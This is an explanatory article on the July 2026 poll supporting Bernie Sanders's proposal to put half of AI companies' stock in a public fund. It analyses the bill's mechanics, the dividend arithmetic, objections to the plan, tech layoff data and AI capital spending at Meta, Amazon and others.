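# Layoffs, AI spending and the July 2026 poll on a public AI wealth fund

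## The proposal to put half of AI companies' stock in a public fund

In July 2026 CNBC, The Next Web and TechRadar reported that 69% of Americans wanted AI companies to give half of their stock to a publicly owned fund. They attributed this support to layoffs at technology companies, jobs lost to AI and companies' rising spending on AI. The figure came from a survey that the research firm Verasight ran in June, when the proposal was less than three weeks old.

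A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a government owns on behalf of its public. Usually, a state invests surplus revenue for long-term savings and stability, according to Patrick Schena (2026). Norway's and Alaska's funds both grew out of oil money. Norway's holds more than $2 trillion. Alaska's holds over $89 billion and paid every Alaskan $1,000 in 2025, according to *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill summary from the office of Bernie Sanders, the independent Vermont senator behind the AI proposal. The US government has no such surplus, so Sanders wants to fill the fund with company stock collected through a tax.

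This tax is unusual because companies would pay it in stock. Companies pay a profit tax in cash from the year's earnings, so OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would owe nothing while it is losing billions of dollars a year. To pay a tax in stock, a company creates new shares and gives them to the government, which then has a claim to part of all later profits and usually a vote as well. The company spends no cash, but its existing shareholders bear the cost because each of their shares now represents a smaller part of the company.

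Capital spending, or capex, is money that a company spends on long-lived assets. In the July coverage, these are mainly chips and data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models.

### What is in the Sanders bill

Sanders announced the plan on June 1, 2026, in a Senate speech, *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), and in a New York Times essay, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. In both, he cites Norway and Alaska, which share out the wealth from a public resource. He argues that the public should own part of what AI companies have built because the companies built their models from books, songs, computer code and social media posts that millions of people made, mostly without asking or paying them. According to Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026), Sanders also argues in the essay that voting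 stock would let the government steer the companies and that the public would collect the gains.

Layoffs are not among these reasons. The essay mentions unemployment only in a quotation from Elon Musk, though Sanders put the threat to jobs first in a statement later that month. Reporters linked the plan to the year's tech layoffs. Catherina Gioino (2026) did so in *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*, published in Fortune on June 3, two weeks before Verasight began its survey.

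Sanders introduced the bill on June 18 as S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). It had no cosponsors, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

The essay names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as targets, but the U.S. Senate's text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers many more companies. The tax applies to any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, computing equipment for AI, AI services or advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Computing equipment includes chips, so a chip designer such as Nvidia would owe the tax alongside its customers.

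Each of these companies would have to issue new shares until the Treasury held 50% of the total. A company with 100 shares outstanding would issue 100 more. The new shares must match the old ones class by class, so if a founder holds special shares with extra votes, the fund would get the same number of them. Sanders calls this a one-time tax, which is a little misleading because the company would also owe the fund one share for every share it issued afterwards, including the stock it pays to employees. This rule keeps new issues from diluting the public's half.

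Half of the votes is enough to block a decision, but not to pass one that every other shareholder opposes. In June Sanders promised the government equal representation on company boards, but the bill would instead let the fund elect as many directors as its shares entitle it to. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and nobody could sue them for doing so at the expense of profits.

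A new body inside the Treasury, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would appoint its seven members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. No more than four could belong to one party. Sanders's office says the candidates would come from a bipartisan list. Under the proposal's text, the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House would provide the lists, and for five of the seven seats they would have to consult senior committee members from both parties. Commissioners could not own stock in the companies, have worked for one in the previous two years, or take a job at one for five years after leaving.

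Many of the largest AI developers also sell advertising, software or cloud storage. Under the bill, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, would require each of these companies to separate its AI business from everything else within 90 days. The fund would take half of the AI business only. Ninety days is very little time to split a company this way. Google, for example, would have to decide which of its data centers, chips and engineers belong to the AI business, when the same ones may also serve its search engine.

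### The promised $1,000

Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates the fund at $7 trillion at current valuations and says that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,029 each for about 340 million people. If the fund were worth 3% less, the payment would fall to about $1,000.

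The fund would reach the estimated $7 trillion only if the AI industry as a whole were worth $14 trillion. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March (The Next Web, *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn*, 2026), so half of OpenAI would supply about 6% of the fund. Much of the remainder would have to come from chipmakers and the AI arms of big technology companies. Sanders's office gives no breakdown, and those AI arms have no market price because they are not yet separate companies. The estimate also assumes that investors would pay the same prices after a forced breakup, with the government holding half of the votes.

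The $1,000 payment would also depend on Congress. The bill authorizes lawmakers to appropriate 5% of the fund's value each year, less running costs, but they would have to vote for the money every time. They could spend it on health care, education and housing as well as on direct payments. The $1,000 figure assumes that all of it goes out as checks.

The fund also needs cash, which is the hardest part. A share yields no money until the company pays a dividend or the owner sells it. If the $350 billion came from dividends alone, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because the other half would go to private shareholders. The commission could sell stock instead, although the bill does not require it to. If it sold 5% of its shares each year, its stake would drop from 50% to 47.5% after one year and to about 30% after ten, and it would lose its guaranteed power to block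 decisions with the first sale. Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, the law professors whose design Sanders took up, argue in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the fund could sell regularly without weakening its influence. That may be roughly right for a few years, since a holder of 40% usually gets its way. They also suggest borrowing against the shares, which would raise cash without a sale but leave the public with a debt.

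A fall in AI stocks would reduce the fund's payments to the public, although Sanders's office says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if the AI boom ends badly. The Treasury would pay nothing for the shares, and the bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing company. But the fund would own half of each company, so it would take half of any fall in the company's value. If AI stocks lost 40%, the fund would shrink to $4.2 trillion and the same 5% payout would come to about $618 a person.

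### What OpenAI and Trump had in mind

OpenAI proposed a public fund two months before Sanders did. Its April policy paper, which the company presents in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) as a starting point for discussion, includes a "Public Wealth Fund" that would pay its returns directly to citizens. AI companies would donate the shares. In *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*, Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports industry estimates of a 1% to 5% stake and points out that a small gift before OpenAI sells shares to the public would cost little and win considerable political goodwill.

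Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked to see Sanders soon after the June announcement, and the two talked for nearly an hour. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting* (Joey Cappelletti and Seung Min Kim, 2026) reports that Altman agreed the public should have equity in AI companies but would not support a 50% stake. Sanders later told NPR that Altman was "not enthusiastic" (*Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*).

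On June 5, President Trump also talked of "pieces" of AI companies going to the American public, which would become a partner in them. He was answering reporters' questions on Air Force One about government stakes in the companies. He gave no percentage or mechanism, according to the transcript Senate Democrats posted, *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026). He mentioned Intel, the chipmaker in which the government had taken a 10% stake the year before, and claimed to have spoken with all of the AI companies. Four people told the Washington Examiner that this claim surprised some of the companies (*Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, 2026).

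On July 2, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered Washington 5% of the company, a stake The Next Web calculates is worth $42.6 billion. Using the same method as for the Sanders fund, that stake would pay each American about $6 a year. Even if every company included in Sanders's $14 trillion gave 5%, the payment would be about $103 a year.

By August, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) were writing in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that public co-ownership of AI had bipartisan consensus. That overstates the agreement. Some prominent people in both parties liked the general idea, but they disagreed about the size of the stake, whether companies could refuse and whether the public would get a vote. Polcz and Bearer-Friend dismiss the voluntary version, in which companies hand over stock in return for lighter regulation, as a bribe. They expect that such shares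 would carry no votes and that a later administration could undo the deal.

### Objections and replies

The bluntest objection is that the tax seizes property. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, writes in *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders’s Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026) that Washington would "confiscate half of private firms". He rejects the comparison with oil because Norway and Alaska invested money from resources that their governments already owned or controlled. Supporters reply that the public supplied AI's raw material, namely everything the models learned from. That is a fair moral point, but it does not fully answer DeHaven's, because no government owns the books and songs used in training. Many of them belong to particular writers and musicians, who under the bill would get the same check as everyone else.

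Supporters also have a legal answer. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite a 1929 decision in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The case shows that a government can take a tax in goods instead of money, but taking oyster shells is very different from taking half of the votes in a company.

DeHaven also objects that the government regulates these companies, buys from them and can prosecute them, so owning their stock would give it a conflict of interest. The proposed safeguards are limits on removing the commission's members, bans on owning stock and a duty to publish the commission's votes every quarter. These would help against corruption but would do little about the conflict of interest, since a government that counts on $350 billion a year from AI companies has a reason to go easy on them whoever casts the votes.

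The proposal could also discourage investment. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, expects that putting the government in the boardroom would slow innovation and deprive consumers of new products. The rule on later share issues may matter more, because the fund must receive a matching share whenever a company issues new stock. Suppose a company worth $200 billion, half owned by the fund and half by private investors, raises $50 billion by selling new stock. The company is now worth $250 billion, of which the fund owns $125 billion and the new investors own the $50 billion they paid for. The original private owners are left with $75 billion, down from $100 billion. In effect, half of the money raised has gone to the fund at their expense, so they would have good reason to borrow instead or to build less.

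Sanders partly accepts this. In the June 18 statement he said that Americans must be able to slow AI down, and lower investment is no great loss to someone who wants that. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue instead that a tax fixed in law is at least predictable, while the terms of a company's private understanding with the White House can change overnight. Their argument gives companies a reason to prefer a statute to a series of deals, but little reason to prefer this statute to no statute at all.

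Critics also warn that development would move abroad. Analysts who spoke to The Center Square, a news service, predicted offshoring and a disadvantage for American companies against foreign rivals. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* opposes the bill as well as the Trump and Altman versions. Sanders's bill includes a rule to address this problem. If a foreign company took over an American AI company, the Treasury would still treat it as American if the old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers and a significant part of its business stayed in the United States. Companies with substantial business in the new home country would be exempt. The rule would stop a company from escaping by changing its address, but it would do much less to stop researchers and investors from starting new companies abroad.

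The objection most relevant to the checks is that several of these companies lose money. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites OpenAI's internal projection of a $14 billion loss for 2026 and xAI's 2025 operating loss of $6.4 billion on half that much revenue. Anthropic was the partial exception, on course for its first profitable quarter. When reporters raised the problem with Sanders, he replied, "We're not buying it. We're getting it" (Munis, 2026, *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*). Getting the stock without buying it removes the risk to taxpayers but does not produce a dividend. Until the companies earn enough to pay one, the $1,000 would have to come from selling the shares or borrowing against them.

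## Tech job cuts in the first half of 2026

Layoffs came first among the explanations given in July for the poll result. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) attributed "close to a third of US layoffs" in the first half of the year to tech companies, but their share was below 2%. Tech companies accounted for close to a third of the job cuts that employers announced publicly, which are a small fraction of all layoffs. Tech companies announced 83% more cuts than in the first half of 2025, and employers named AI as a reason far more often.

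### What employers announced

The third goes back to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026), published on July 1. Challenger is an outplacement firm, which employers pay to help laid-off workers find new jobs. It also keeps a monthly count of the job cuts that US-based employers announce, using sources such as public statements and government filings, according to CFO Dive. From January through June it counted 443,604 cuts. Tech companies announced 139,156 of them, or 31%, which the firm described as "nearly a third of all job cuts announced this year". HR Dive (2026), a trade publication, left out "announced" and reported the share as nearly a third of all US job cuts, which is not true of the whole economy.

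The table compares the 2026 figures with those in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2025). AI-attributed cuts are those for which the employer named AI as a reason.

| Announced job cuts, January to June | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 76,214 | 139,156 |
| Government | 288,628 | 17,790 |
| All other industries | 379,466 | 286,658 |
| Total | 744,308 | 443,604 |
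| Technology's share of the total | 10% | 31% |
| AI-attributed cuts, all industries | 75 | 101,743 |

Tech's share of announced job cuts tripled, but much of that increase reflects unusually large government cuts a year earlier. In early 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, known as DOGE, removed hundreds of thousands of federal jobs, which raised the total and lowered every other industry's share. Excluding government, tech's share rose from 17% to 33%. Announced cuts outside tech and government fell by about a quarter. Cuts at retailers, for example, fell from 79,865 to 12,736. Cuts at transportation companies rose from 8,419 to 40,970, but in general cuts were concentrating in tech rather than spreading to other industries.

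Challenger, Gray & Christmas also calls this the second-highest first half since 2020, behind only 2025, but its own quarterly figures for the first half of 2023 add up to a higher total, 458,209. By May, according to the firm's *Challenger Report* (2026), announced cuts for the year were roughly even with 2024. In June, the month of the Verasight survey, announced cuts fell by more than half to the lowest monthly total since December, and those in tech fell from 38,242 to 15,503.

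The rise in AI-attributed cuts is the sharpest change in the table, but the 2025 figure of 75 makes it look bigger than it was. In that half-year the firm put another 20,000 cuts under "technological update", which it marked as possibly AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, suspected at the time that some AI cuts were being counted there. In early 2026 only 1,353 cuts were under that heading. The two headings together rose from about 20,000 cuts in early 2025 to 103,000 in early 2026, so a fivefold increase is a fairer estimate than the thousandfold increase under the AI heading alone.

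Much of this increase was also recent. Through the end of April, employers had attributed 53,058 of the year's cuts to market and economic conditions, still the most common reason (CBS News, 2026), so they must have attributed fewer to AI. By the end of June, the AI total had reached 101,743, so at least 48,000 AI-attributed cuts, nearly half of that total, came in May and June.

An announced cut is a plan, which a company may carry out over many months or revise. The firm notes that some of the reductions are early retirements and similar arrangements. But the count misses small layoffs that employers don't announce, and it cannot include jobs that companies stop filling when people leave.

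### The 312,000 projection

TechRadar's *The fate of humanity must not be decided behind closed doors* (2026) gave different numbers, with more than 166,000 tech layoffs so far in 2026 and 312,000 expected by the end of the year. The projection comes from TrueUp, a job search platform that tracks layoffs at tech companies. According to CFO Brew's *Tech layoffs are officially getting hard to count* (2026), TrueUp counts both people who have already lost their jobs and people whose employer has announced cuts. The Challenger count also combines actual and planned job losses.

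TrueUp also counts jobs worldwide, and IBTimes UK's *Tech Layoffs Surge to 59,000 in 2026* (2026) used its data in March for a story about the global tech sector. The 166,000 therefore includes jobs outside the United States, although TechRadar presented it alongside a forecast for American workers. It cannot be used to check Challenger's 139,156, because the two figures cover different places and slightly different dates. *Tech layoffs near 154,000 in 2026 amid AI restructuring* (Dayanand, 2026) reports a similar global count of nearly 154,000 by July 2, but it and TrueUp both give 246,000 for 2025, so they may share data.

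The projection appears to extend the daily average over a full year. The 166,000 cuts in the 194 days to July 13 average about 856 a day, or 312,000 a year. IBTimes UK used much the same method in March, when the average was 704 a day, and projected 265,000.

Projecting a annual total from the daily pace works badly for layoffs because a few very large ones make up much of the total. In March, Oracle accounted for 30,000 of nearly 50,000 tech cuts. Multiplying the daily pace assumes that cuts like Oracle's will continue all year, which adds about 26,000 to the projection beyond the 30,000 Oracle made. Without that addition, the projection for 2026 would be about 286,000, still well above the 2025 total. Another cut of Oracle's size in the autumn would have made the original projection roughly right, but the daily pace gives no reason to expect one.

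### Tech's share of all layoffs

Calculating tech's real share of US layoffs requires a count of all layoffs, which neither tracker attempts. The federal government produces one every month through the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), which samples about 21,000 workplaces. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) gives the results through May, the latest available in mid-July. Its "layoffs and discharges" category covers every departure the employer initiates, including mass layoffs, plant closings, firings for misconduct and the end of seasonal jobs. The published figures do not give employers' reasons, so they cannot show how many of these departures were related to AI.

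US employers laid off or discharged 8.63 million people from January through May 2026, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) data. The monthly figures were 1.66 million in January, 1.71 million in February, 1.88 million in March, 1.67 million in April and 1.71 million in May. Tech companies announced 123,653 cuts in the same five months, equal to 1.4% of the official total. Announced cuts in all industries numbered 397,755, equal to 4.6% of the total, and cuts attributed to AI were equal to 1%.

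The comparison is rough because the 8.63 million includes many people who were not laid off in the everyday sense, such as workers fired for misconduct and seasonal workers whose jobs ended. But even if only half were laid off in that sense, tech's share would still be under 3%. It would be lower still after excluding the announced cuts that had not happened yet and any that were at offices abroad.

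The official numbers also show no general wave of layoffs. Employers laid off or discharged 1.67 million people in May 2025 and 1.71 million in May 2026, about 1.1% of all workers in both months. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, said that rate was well within its recent range. In March, CPA Practice Advisor's *U.S. Job Openings Broadly Picked Up in January, Layoffs Fell* reported that layoffs were not widespread, despite the news from companies such as Oracle and Block.

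However, JOLTS could easily miss the tech cuts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change in total layoffs as statistically significant only if it is at least 237,000, according to its *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes* (2026). Even if tech companies had carried out all 139,156 of their announced cuts in a single month, the total might not have changed by that much. A flat national figure is therefore good evidence against mass layoffs across the economy, but very little evidence about one industry.

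The information sector is the closest official category to tech, and includes much of the software industry along with publishing and broadcasting. Layoffs in the sector rose from 34,000 in May 2025 to 51,000 in May 2026. One month is weak evidence because the sample is small, but the sector had at least 50,000 layoffs in each of the first five months of 2026, compared with 39,000 in April 2025 and 34,000 in May 2025. Its layoff rate in May 2026 was 1.8%, well above the national rate.

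Finding another job was also getting harder. Open positions in the information sector fell by 30% in a year, from 109,000 to 76,000, while openings in the whole economy rose slightly. Indeed Hiring Lab described the national job market as functioning but with little movement. In June 2026, software engineers had good reason to fear a layoff, and more reason than in 2025 to worry about finding work afterward. Most other workers saw the same headlines but were no more likely to be laid off than a year before.

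### The reasons employers gave

Block, the payments company led by the Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey, made one of the deepest cuts. It eliminated 4,000 jobs in February, about 40% of its staff, according to *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (Helhoski and VanderKnyff, 2026). Amazon announced about 16,000 cuts in January, on top of 14,000 the previous October. IBTimes UK named Amazon, Block and the software company Atlassian as the leaders among companies that cited AI for job cuts while taking in record revenues.

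An employer that cites AI in a layoff announcement may believe that software can now do the work of the people who are leaving, or it may need their salaries to pay for AI. Helhoski and VanderKnyff report that several major companies gave the second kind of reason, pointing to their investments in AI research and development. Fortune's *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (2026) notes that Microsoft cut nearly 5,000 jobs in early July while it was spending billions on data centers. Andy Challenger said of the spring's layoffs that, whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, the money for those jobs was going to AI.

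Nicole Bachaud, an economist at the job site ZipRecruiter, suggested in comments to HR Brew, quoted by CFO Brew, that employers now want different skills and that some of the turnover comes from their working out who is right for the role. A company that does this may lay off a thousand people and replace many of them within the year, but layoff counts would not show the new hires.

The reason for a layoff may not matter much to the person who loses the job, but it matters a good deal when using layoffs as evidence about AI. If AI is now doing the work, the cuts are early evidence of what it can replace. If companies are cutting payroll to pay for data centers, the cuts show only how much they are willing to risk on AI, and some of the jobs could come back when the spending slows.

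### Whether AI was an excuse

In a Harris Poll for the career-services company INTOO, nearly 70% of workers thought that companies often use "AI layoffs" as an excuse for cutting costs (Slack-Jorgensen, 2026, *The Majority of Employees See ‘AI Layoffs’ As an Excuse*). This poll measures suspicion, since most employees don't know how their company chose whom to lay off. The suspicion is still reasonable, because blaming AI lets a chief executive sound forward-looking instead of admitting to weak sales or careless hiring.

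The tech sector's history is better evidence for the skeptics. Tech's announced cuts through April 2026 were the highest since 2023, when the sector went through a comparable round of layoffs. Employers rarely cited AI then. From 2023 through 2025, companies in all industries cited it for about 72,000 cuts, fewer than in the first half of 2026. Tech companies can evidently cut many jobs for reasons other than AI, and some of the 2026 cuts would probably have happened without it.

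The totals are also consistent with employers relabeling layoffs they were going to make anyway. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, cuts attributed to AI and technological updates rose by about 83,000, but total cuts outside government fell by about 30,000, so cuts for other reasons must have fallen sharply. The totals don't prove relabeling, because some of the other reasons faded on their own. Retailers, for example, announced 67,000 fewer cuts, and in 2025 the firm had linked their troubles to tariffs, inflation and uncertainty.

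Gallup found that 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason for their layoff, but workers might never learn that their employer cut their jobs to help pay for a data center.

Employers can also have reasons not to mention AI. In 2025, Andy Challenger suspected that companies were using a vaguer phrase to hide cuts caused by AI. If he was right, the true number that year was higher than the reported one, and part of the later surge came from companies becoming more willing to name AI. The 2026 figures would then be more accurate than those for 2025, but the surge would still exaggerate the change in AI's effect on job cuts.

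Employment data also provide some evidence that AI is reducing tech jobs, beyond what employers say. In Goldman Sachs' *How will AI affect the US labor market*, economist Joseph Briggs points out that the tech sector's share of total employment has fallen below its long-term trend. This would happen if AI were replacing tech workers, but also if companies had hired too many people earlier or were now spending money on chips instead of staff, so the decline cannot settle the dispute.

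The theory that companies used AI as an excuse for layoffs goes too far if it means that AI had nothing to do with them. Tech companies announced about 63,000 more cuts than a year earlier, and the official figures for the information sector also rose, so more people in the industry were losing their jobs, whatever reasons companies gave. But the 101,743 figure counts cuts that employers attributed to AI, and the layoff counts available by mid-July did not show how many of those workers an AI system had replaced.

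### Goldman Sachs's 15 million

The Next Web and TechRadar also cited a much larger number, which is a forecast. In June 2026 Briggs raised his estimate of the share of US jobs that generative AI could displace from 6–7% to more than 9%. That would be about 15 million workers over ten years, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs*.

Fortune (2026) described in January how Briggs and a colleague, Sarah Dong, had reached the earlier figure. They used Labor Department data on jobs to estimate that AI could automate 25% of all work hours. They then assumed that AI would raise labor productivity by 15% and applied the historical ratio of jobs lost to productivity gains from technology, which gave a loss of 6–7% of jobs. The June estimate is instead based on the flow of workers out of existing jobs. That flow includes people who lose one job and soon find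 another, which may be one reason the new figure is higher.

Displacement in this sense is different from lasting unemployment. In Goldman Sachs' *How will AI impact the labor market*, Briggs expects the economy to create more than enough jobs to reemploy the displaced workers. His first reason is that new kinds of positions created by technology have accounted for about 85% of job growth over the past 80 years. His second is that the US labor market already has high turnover, with around 30 million jobs created and 29 million lost every year, according to the Miami Herald (2026).

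Over ten years, 15 million displaced workers averages 1.5 million a year. That is 5% of the jobs the economy creates annually, so Briggs says a 5% increase in job creation would be enough to reabsorb everyone. It is also about 0.9% of the labor force, so even if nobody displaced in a given year found work before the end of it, the unemployment rate would rise by less than one percentage point. Briggs expects the increase to stay below one point in any single year.

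The effect of job losses on unemployment depends heavily on how long people stay out of work. If 1.5 million people lose their jobs each year and each needs six months to find another, about 750,000 extra people are unemployed at any time, or roughly 0.45% of the labor force. If they need two years, the number is 3 million, or 1.8%. According to eWeek's *Goldman Sachs*, the bank's earlier research found that unemployment from new technology has usually faded within about two years. That finding concerns the economy as a whole, and a 55-year-old programmer can still end up in a job that pays half as much.

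The estimate also assumes that the losses arrive fairly evenly. If half of them came in the first three years, 2.5 million jobs would be lost each year, and job creation would have to speed up by more than 8% to keep pace. Briggs has warned about this since March. The Miami Herald said June's weak job growth of 57,000 fit such a scenario, although a single month is very little evidence. Employers attributed about 17,000 announced cuts a month to AI in the first half of 2026, well short of the average of 125,000 displaced workers a month that Briggs expects. Unannounced cuts would narrow the gap by an unknown amount.

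The more basic weakness is that both reasons for optimism come from earlier technologies. Tractors and computers eliminated some kinds of work and left people free to do others. The forecast depends on the assumption that AI will do the same and won't learn the new jobs about as quickly as people do. Eighty years of data cannot test that assumption, because no technology in that period could do such a wide range of office work.

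Sam Altman is also optimistic. The Next Web reports that he has argued an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely. He has an interest in saying so, since the Sanders bill would take half of OpenAI's stock. But his claim is compatible with Briggs's estimate. Over a decade, 15 million people could lose their jobs, most of them could find others, and unemployment might never rise high enough to count as an apocalypse.

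The Next Web concludes that if Altman is right, a policy premised on mass job displacement is solving the wrong problem. That would be a serious objection to a fund meant only to support the unemployed, but Sanders's argument that the public supplied the training material does not depend on job losses.

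## AI capital spending while jobs were being cut

The July coverage also cited the rise in AI spending, which was very fast at the largest tech companies. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle all cut thousands of jobs between January and mid-July 2026 while planning to spend far more on data centers and chips. Meta's executives said openly that the two were connected, but the savings from the layoffs could cover only a small part of the spending.

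### Spending and job cuts at five companies

The table uses the forecasts in force in mid-July. Oracle issued its forecast in June. The others date from April or earlier, because those companies did not report their next results until late July.

| Company | Capital spending, 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026 | Job cuts, January to mid-July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $131.8 billion | $44.2 billion | about $200 billion | about 16,000 |
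| Microsoft | not reported by calendar year | $31.9 billion | about $190 billion | nearly 5,000, plus voluntary retirements |
| Alphabet | $91.4 billion | $35.7 billion | $180–190 billion | none in its April outlook |
| Meta | about $72 billion | $19.8 billion | $125–145 billion | about 8,000, plus about 1,500 in an earlier round |
| Oracle | $55.7 billion (June 2025 to May 2026) | part of the $55.7 billion | about $70 billion (June 2026 to May 2027) | about 30,000 |

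Amazon's annual results show that its spending had already jumped in 2025, from $83.0 billion in 2024. In the first quarter of 2026, the company spent 77% more than a year earlier (Amazon, 2026). The $200 billion plan also covers robots and satellites (Fortune, 2026), so not all of it is for AI.

RBN Energy's *Q1 2026 Earnings Calls* (2026) gives Alphabet's total capital spending for 2025, and SiliconANGLE (2026) gives Meta's. Microsoft's financial year ends in June. Its spending in the first calendar quarter of 2026 was 49% higher than a year earlier, according to Quartr's *Microsoft (MSFT) Q3 2026 earnings summary*. Oracle's spending rose 162% in its latest financial year, which ended in May, according to Chowdhry's *Oracle* (2026). Oracle plans to spend a net $70 billion the following year, and The Next Web reports that prepayments for components would add another $20 billion to $25 billion.

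Some of the increase reflects higher prices. Microsoft (2026) attributed about $25 billion of its $190 billion plan to more expensive components. Meta raised its forecast by $10 billion in April, mostly for the same reason. In Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg singled out the price of memory chips.

Companies cutting jobs were also raising their AI spending, but the two did not always go together. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to roughly double its capital spending. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Anat Ashkenazi announced no layoffs and expected to keep hiring in AI and cloud computing. Block, a payments company, made one of the year's deepest cuts but was not building data centers on anything like Alphabet's scale.

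Job cuts did not always shrink the workforce. Amazon ended 2025 with 1,576,000 employees, 1% more than a year earlier, although it had announced 14,000 corporate cuts in October. Meta's headcount at the end of March, before its main round of layoffs, was also up 1% on the year. Its pay costs had grown mainly because it was hiring technical staff, especially AI specialists. Microsoft's headcount did fall, and finance chief Amy Hood expected it to fall again in the financial year starting in July.

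### Cuts to help pay for AI

Meta's executives linked job cuts to AI spending three times in eight days. On April 23, Meta announced in an internal memo that it would lay off about 8,000 people, 10% of its staff, and leave 6,000 open positions unfilled. Janelle Gale, Meta's head of human resources, wrote that this would help "offset the other investments we're making", according to OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026). Finance chief Susan Li gave investors much the same explanation on April 29.

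Zuckerberg was blunter at a staff meeting the next day. According to a Reuters report republished by Hiru News, he told employees that Meta had two major costs, computing and people. Spending more on one left less for the other, he said, so the company had to shrink a little.

Amazon and Microsoft gave different reasons. In Amazon (2026), the memo announcing the January cuts, human resources chief Beth Galetti wrote of removing layers of management and bureaucracy. Hood said that Microsoft wanted teams with "pace and agility". Neither mentioned the cost of data centers as a reason for having fewer employees. That is only weak evidence that cost played no part, since few executives would want to tell employees that their jobs are being cut to pay for chips.

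Amazon had a reason to look for savings. Its free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March from $25.9 billion a year earlier. Amazon attributed the drop mainly to its investments, particularly in AI. It also took on $53.4 billion of new long-term debt in the first quarter.

Oracle was under more financial pressure, with free cash flow of minus $23.7 billion for the year to May. It said it raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion by selling stock that year, and expected to raise about $40 billion more the next year.

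### What Meta saved by cutting 8,000 jobs

Meta's figures allow a rough estimate of how much layoffs can contribute. The company does not state its average cost per employee, but its accounts are enough to work out a range. In the first quarter, Meta (2026) recorded $6.03 billion of pay in stock for 77,986 employees. At an annual rate, that is about $309,000 per person before salary, so the average cost must be higher.

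At the other extreme, Meta's total costs for the quarter, excluding equipment depreciation, were $27.4 billion. If all of that had gone to staff, the average employee would have cost about $1.4 million a year. The real figure must be much lower, because the total also includes electricity, rented computing and other expenses. The middle row of the table assumes $500,000 per employee. The last column compares the savings with $135 billion, the midpoint of Meta's spending plan for 2026.

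| Cost per employee per year | Savings from 8,000 jobs | Share of capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| $309,000 (stock pay alone) | $2.5 billion | 1.8% |
| $500,000 (assumed) | $4.0 billion | 3.0% |
| $1.4 million (upper limit) | $11.3 billion | 8.3% |

Cutting 8,000 jobs at $500,000 each would save enough to cover about 11 days of Meta's capital spending. Including the 6,000 unfilled positions would raise the savings to $7 billion, or about 5% of the spending. The actual savings from the layoffs may be lower than the table suggests, because Meta's highly paid AI researchers raise the average and were probably not the people being laid off.

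The savings in 2026 would be smaller still. According to SiliconANGLE, laid-off US workers were to receive 16 weeks of base pay plus two weeks for every year of service. Someone with five years at Meta would get 26 weeks' pay. The year had 32 weeks left after the layoffs on May 20, so Meta would save about six weeks of that person's salary before January.

Meta raised its spending forecast by $10 billion in April. At $500,000 per job per year, cutting 8,000 jobs would take two and a half years to save that much. The company could have afforded to keep those employees. It had $12.4 billion left over in the first quarter after paying for data centers and equipment, and held $81.2 billion in cash and securities.

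The savings look more significant next to Meta's profit. A company that buys a $10 billion data center spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the building and equipment, and subtracts a portion, called depreciation, from each year's profit. Meta's depreciation rose from $3.9 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $6.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026, an increase of $8.4 billion at an annual rate. Savings of $4 billion would cover nearly half of that increase. Meta had told investors to expect a higher operating profit than in 2025, and in April it raised its forecast for capital spending but left its forecast for total expenses unchanged. Paying fewer salaries would make it easier to meet the profit and total expense forecasts.

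The claim that layoffs fund AI fairly describes Zuckerberg's stated motive but is misleading about the source of the money, almost all of which comes from selling advertising. Without the layoffs, Meta could have built the same data centers and reported a somewhat lower profit.

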